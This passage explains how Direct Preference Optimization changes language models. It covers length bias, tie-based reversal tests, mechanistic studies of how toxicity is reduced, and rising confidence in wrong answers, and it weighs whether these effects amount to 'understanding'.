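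The last check is for harmful compliance. It belongs in every run, even those meant to make the model safer, because in the experiment described earlier, training on refusals more than halved one model's refusal rate. The developer compares the two models on unsafe requests phrased in several ways, sampling each request many times at the temperature users will get. If a model complies with a request once in 20 times on average, one sample has a 5% chance of revealing it, and 20 samples have a 64% chance. The test should also include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

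## What DPO changes inside the model, and whether that is understanding

People often describe DPO as teaching a model to understand what people prefer. Understanding has no agreed definition, so nobody can check that description as it stands, but it implies at least three claims that researchers can test:

- The preference carries over to prompts and wordings outside the training data.
- The model follows the reason for the labels, rather than another feature that tends to come with it.
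- The preference appears in the model's internal computation, so that changing the right part of the computation changes what the model writes.

### What a comparison leaves open

The label on the earlier pair about freezing rice doesn't show whether the chosen answer was preferred for its safety advice or its length, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two texts. Favouring either feature would rank the chosen answer higher, so training on the pair pushes the model towards both.

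Other pairs can help to separate correctness from length, but often not completely. Suppose every chosen answer in a dataset is correct, every rejected one is wrong, and the chosen answer is longer in 80% of the pairs. Let C be the implicit reward that a simple model gives an answer for being correct, and L the implicit reward it gives for being the longer answer.

| Pairs | Share of the data | Margin |
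|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is longer | 80% | C + L |
| Chosen answer is shorter | 20% | C − L |

Both rewards start at zero, so every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. All the pairs push C up, while 80% push L up and 20% push it down, so L at first rises 60% as fast as C. Later, the pairs with a shorter winner have smaller margins and therefore larger weights. L stops changing when the two groups balance:

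0.8 × σ(−C − L) = 0.2 × σ(−C + L)

Once C is large, this happens at L = ln 2, or about 0.69. The model then predicts a 67% chance that the longer of two equally correct answers is preferred, even though length did not decide any of the labels.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for policies in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising term. It identifies two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight. The feature may be more common in chosen responses, as length is in the example, or it may correlate with a feature that does matter and gain some of its predictive value. Both depend on how the developers collected the data, so adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove the effect.

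However, unlimited data would bring the weight on length to zero if people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the policy could compute the true scores. The example does not meet the first condition because the correct answer always wins.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Length is the easiest correlated feature to measure. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, counted tokens in two human-labelled datasets. The responses people chose were, on average, only slightly longer than the ones they rejected: 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts.

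They trained Pythia-2.8B on each dataset and sampled 256 answers to held-out prompts. The model's answers were, on average, about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers, as expected, since a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. The overshoot resembles the one in Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings.

The tendency to write long responses carried over to new prompts. Transfer by itself is therefore weak evidence of understanding, because a feature that is only correlated with the labels, such as length, can transfer as easily as the reason for the labels.

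Longer answers might also be better, in which case the model would have learned something useful. To separate the two possibilities, Park and colleagues added a penalty of α (alpha) per token to the reward. The same algebra that gives the DPO loss then gives

loss = −ln σ( margin + α × (tokens in chosen − tokens in rejected) )

Suppose α is 0.01. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 0.5, so the pair's gradient weight at the first step is 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Pairs in which the shorter response was chosen therefore have more influence.

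With the penalty, answers were much shorter and closer in length to those of the SFT model. GPT-4 compared them with the dataset's chosen responses, and the win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, so removing the extra text should have lowered the win rate more if that text had been useful. Much of the added length seems to have come from the correlation in the data.

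Some of the penalised runs produced answers of the same average length as runs with β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model. The model must have learned something besides writing longer answers to achieve those gains, though the experiment doesn't identify what.

### Reversing the correlation

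A stricter test reverses the correlation between a feature and the labels after training. A model that has learned the reason for the labels should remain accurate. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) built two such tasks for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in *Selective Tie Learning*.

In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. The better hotel depends on price, distance, star rating and a random quality score. Seven other details, such as the building's age, tend to favour the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. In the other task, the safer of two responses is always the preferred one. The researchers inserted copies of an emoji into both responses, usually more in the safer one during training and fewer in the safer one during the test.

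Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the irrelevant feature. For the emoji task, a tie pairs a safe response that contains emojis with the same response without them. They choose at random which one to label as preferred.

A tie works because its two responses differ in nothing else that the loss could reward. If m is the margin in favour of the emoji version, the average push against that version is proportional to

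½ × (σ(m) − σ(−m))

This is 0.17 at a margin of 0.69, the margin for length in the earlier example. It falls to zero when the model gives both versions the same implicit reward, so a tie stops affecting the model once the feature no longer affects the reward. Moya and colleagues therefore compared adding random ties with adding the ties with the largest margins, in either direction, after ordinary DPO.

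| Accuracy with the correlation reversed | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The choice of ties made a difference, which suggests that the irrelevant features played a part. Even with the better ties, accuracy on the emoji task was poor, although the safer response had won every comparison in training. The model is small and the researchers deliberately made the correlations strong, so these figures don't show how badly an ordinary DPO model would do.

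The method also depends on someone knowing which feature to vary. That is simple for emojis but hard for a general dataset. Curci and colleagues suspected that formatting revealed the labels in their data, but they did not try removing it because the relevant features differ between subjects and nobody can list them all in advance. A model may therefore pass every reversal test its developers think of and still depend on a feature they missed.

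### Inside a model trained to avoid toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the preference in the internal computation of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million weights. Each layer adds its results to the hidden state, and neurons produce much of what is added. A neuron compares the hidden state with a fixed list of weights, then adds a multiple of a second list, its value vector, to the hidden state. The better the match, the larger the multiple.

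The researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the hidden state, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's hidden state lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

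For DPO, they used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2 wrote the chosen continuations by always taking the most likely next token. The rejected continuations were toxic and came from a program that used the probe to steer GPT-2. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. They then tested the model on 1,199 prompts from a different source, selected because they tend to draw out extremely toxic text.

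| Measurement | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Overlap with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences (F1) | 0.193 | 0.195 |

After DPO, the model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of an expletive, yet its weights had barely changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means the two point in exactly the same direction).

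The neurons that add those value vectors had become less active because small changes throughout the layers had shifted the hidden state away from the values that activate them most. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they show that the original behaviour can be restored.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) tests how much of the drop in toxicity comes from dampening those neurons. The researchers took each model before DPO, set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO, and left the rest unchanged. If DPO worked only by dampening the toxic neurons, making this change to them would lower toxicity as much as DPO did.

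| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect explained | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

The score for GPT-2 before DPO differs from Lee and colleagues' 0.453 because the two studies used different programs to rate toxicity.

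The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons added less in the toxic direction or more in the opposite one, while the others shifted toward toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell about as much as it had with DPO, and more in GPT-2 and Mistral. This is partly because they had selected these neurons for shifting away from toxicity.

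Their second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no measurements from the DPO models. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe's direction, or with its opposite, and raised or lowered each one's activation by 1%, whichever should reduce toxicity. Toxicity fell to between 0.125 and 0.241, at least as low as with DPO in all four models. Overlap with real text also fell in all four, from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama, so the edit did some harm that DPO had avoided. The experiment still shows that tiny changes spread across many neurons are enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

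This is consistent with Sasaki and Sato's finding that a pair's gradient is close to zero for more than 90% of the weights, because the two studies measured different things. A change to a few weights in an early layer alters the hidden state that every later layer receives, so it can shift the activations of neurons whose own weights have hardly changed.

Both toxicity studies show that the preference has a measurable effect inside the model, but not that DPO taught it the concept of toxicity. The probe worked before DPO, so GPT-2 already had the information needed to tell toxic text from harmless text. The studies also don't rule out that the model learned from a feature correlated with toxicity. The chosen and rejected texts also differed in how the program generated them, so the model could have lowered its loss partly by moving towards its own most likely wording.

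### Layers that still oppose the preference

*MetaSteer* (2026) describes how the preference between two responses that differ by one token depends on the hidden state. The difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities is the inner product of the hidden state and the difference between their output vectors. In the earlier example with "No" and "Never", the hidden state was (2, 1) and the difference between the output vectors was (−0.5, 1). Their inner product was 0, so the tokens were equally likely. The first step moved the hidden state to (1.5, 2), which raised the inner product to 1.25 and made "No" 3.5 times as likely as "Never".

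*MetaSteer* treats DPO as roughly a shift of the hidden state along one such direction. This is a useful approximation for a single prediction, but it doesn't show how the layers produce the shift or whether one direction is enough for a whole paragraph.

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined each layer's contribution. Their main test gives the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining, then asks a question about it. The preferred answer follows the passage. For 300 such questions, they removed the outputs of Llama 3 8B's attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, one layer at a time. A layer had been supporting the preference if removing its output shrank the preferred answer's lead over the alternative, and opposing it if the lead grew.

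For 283 of the 300 questions, at least one layer raised the preferred token's logit relative to the alternative's by more than 0.5, and at least one other lowered it by more than 0.5. DPO changed these effects considerably, reversing the direction of the average effect in eight of the 32 layers. But 11 layers still lowered the preferred token's relative logit on average after DPO, and chance is an unlikely explanation for eight of them.

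On a larger test, DPO nevertheless raised the share of outputs containing the preferred answer from 59.4% to 88.9%. The preference thus appears inside the model as a changed balance between layers, some of which still favour the answer from memory. Removing a layer can disturb the layers after it, so the measured effect isn't purely that layer's own contribution.

### The case for calling it understanding

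None of this internal evidence shows that the learning is superficial, because how far the weights moved gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed. Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a hidden state has 1,024 entries, a token's output vector has entries of 0.5 or −0.5, and training shifts each entry of the hidden state by 0.01, with the same sign as the corresponding output entry. The token's logit rises by 1,024 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5.12, which multiplies its odds against any token whose logit stays the same by about 167.

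It is also unreasonable to expect DPO to erase a model's knowledge of the behaviour it discourages. Rafailov and colleagues describe the aim as selecting desired behaviour from a model's "very wide *knowledge and abilities*". They want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but to write code like the best in its training data. Likewise, a model that helps moderate a forum has to recognise insults that it should never write. Toxic value vectors that remain after training are compatible with the aim of selecting behaviour.

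A model needs to learn much less from preference labels if it already has the necessary concepts. Six thousand binary labels contain at most 750 bytes of information. That could not be enough to teach a system with no knowledge of language what toxicity is, but it may be enough for a model that already separates toxic from harmless text and needs only to favour one of them.

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment supports this view. They froze all of a model's weights and trained between 256 and 16,384 extra numbers that adjust the hidden state at a few places. GPT-J's win rate against human-written summaries of Reddit posts rose from 44.4% to 61.7%, compared with 62.1% for a version trained with DPO. Such a small addition probably redirects abilities the model already has. DPO may not work the same way, since different changes can produce similar behaviour.

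There is also evidence that DPO's effects transfer beyond the training data. Lee and colleagues trained a model on encyclopedia sentences and tested it on prompts chosen to provoke abuse, and its toxicity more than halved. The 2023 summarisation models kept some of their quality on news articles. Ren and Sutherland found that rewordings of the chosen response kept more of their probability than rewordings of the rejected one. A model that had memorised exact strings would not show this difference.

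People often can't explain their own preferences, and they also rely on misleading cues. We judge whether they understand a preference mainly by what they do in new situations. If a DPO model passed the same kind of test across many situations, including ones designed to expose shortcuts, anyone who denied that it understood the preference because of how it was trained would need a separate argument.

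This is good evidence that DPO can teach a model to apply a concept it already has. It is weaker evidence about what people prefer in general, because most of it concerns a single, easily measured quality. A preference for less toxic text is much simpler than a preference for good advice, in which accuracy, tact and brevity may conflict.

### More confidence in wrong answers

People generally want true answers and some warning when an answer may be wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to study how training affects both. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

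The clearest comparison uses Tülu 3 8B, which has a public version from each stage of training. Its answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so changes in length can't explain much of the difference.

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
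| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

The last column follows from the other two. DPO made the model confident about many more correct answers, but confident errors rose faster, so high confidence became a less reliable sign of a correct answer. Every other stage had the same effect. The paper's headline figure, a 10- to 35-fold rise in confident errors across five model families, covers all training after pretraining, not just DPO.

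The squeezing effect is a possible explanation, since it moves probability to the most likely tokens whether or not they are correct. Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which rewards ever larger margins. Both explanations could be true, but neither the loss nor the margin directly measures the model's confidence in a fact that no training pair mentions.

The researchers tested their explanation by training Mistral 7B Instruct for up to ten passes over 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The model began with 1,615 confident errors. After one pass of ordinary DPO, it had 1,630 confident errors and an accuracy of 47.6%. After eight passes, it had 2,409 and its accuracy had fallen to 43.8%. When they changed the loss so that a pair no longer updated the model once its margin reached a ceiling of at most 3.8, the model had 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its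 accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

This supports the view that growing margins cause part of the problem, at least in long runs. One short pass made almost no difference. The problem doesn't arise in every model. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth in confidence under ordinary DPO, and the ceiling barely affected that model.

UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, which rated truthfulness and honesty as well as helpfulness. Training a model to prefer the more truthful of two responses still doesn't teach it when to doubt its own answer to a different question. The data would need pairs in which the preferred response admits uncertainty when the model is likely to be wrong and answers plainly when it is likely to be right.

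### What can be said of a DPO-trained model

The most accurate descriptions of DPO's effect state which behaviour changed and under what test conditions. A larger margin on the training pairs supports only the weakest description, and stronger ones need different evidence.

| Description | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model now gives the chosen responses more probability, relative to the rejected ones, than it did before | Margins on those pairs |
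| The model writes less toxic text | Samples from new prompts, including prompts from other sources |
| The model favours safe answers because they are safe | Tests in which safety conflicts with length, style and other likely cues |
| The model represents the preference internally | Changes to its internal computation that alter the behaviour as predicted |
| The model understands what people prefer | All of the above for many kinds of preference, including cases where two preferences conflict |

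The toxicity experiments support the second description for the models and prompts the researchers tested. They also support the fourth, if "represents" means only that the hidden state contains information about toxicity and that this information affects the output. The third description remains largely unproved outside artificial tasks. A developer who wants to make that claim can write a few hundred pairs in which the better answer is shorter or plainer, then check whether the model still favours it.

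For the last description, the labels also need to be checked against people's preferences. Many labels now come from an AI judge or an assumption about model size, and AI judges often disagree with people. A model could perfectly learn such a judge's preferences, and the reasons for them, and still be wrong about what its users want.
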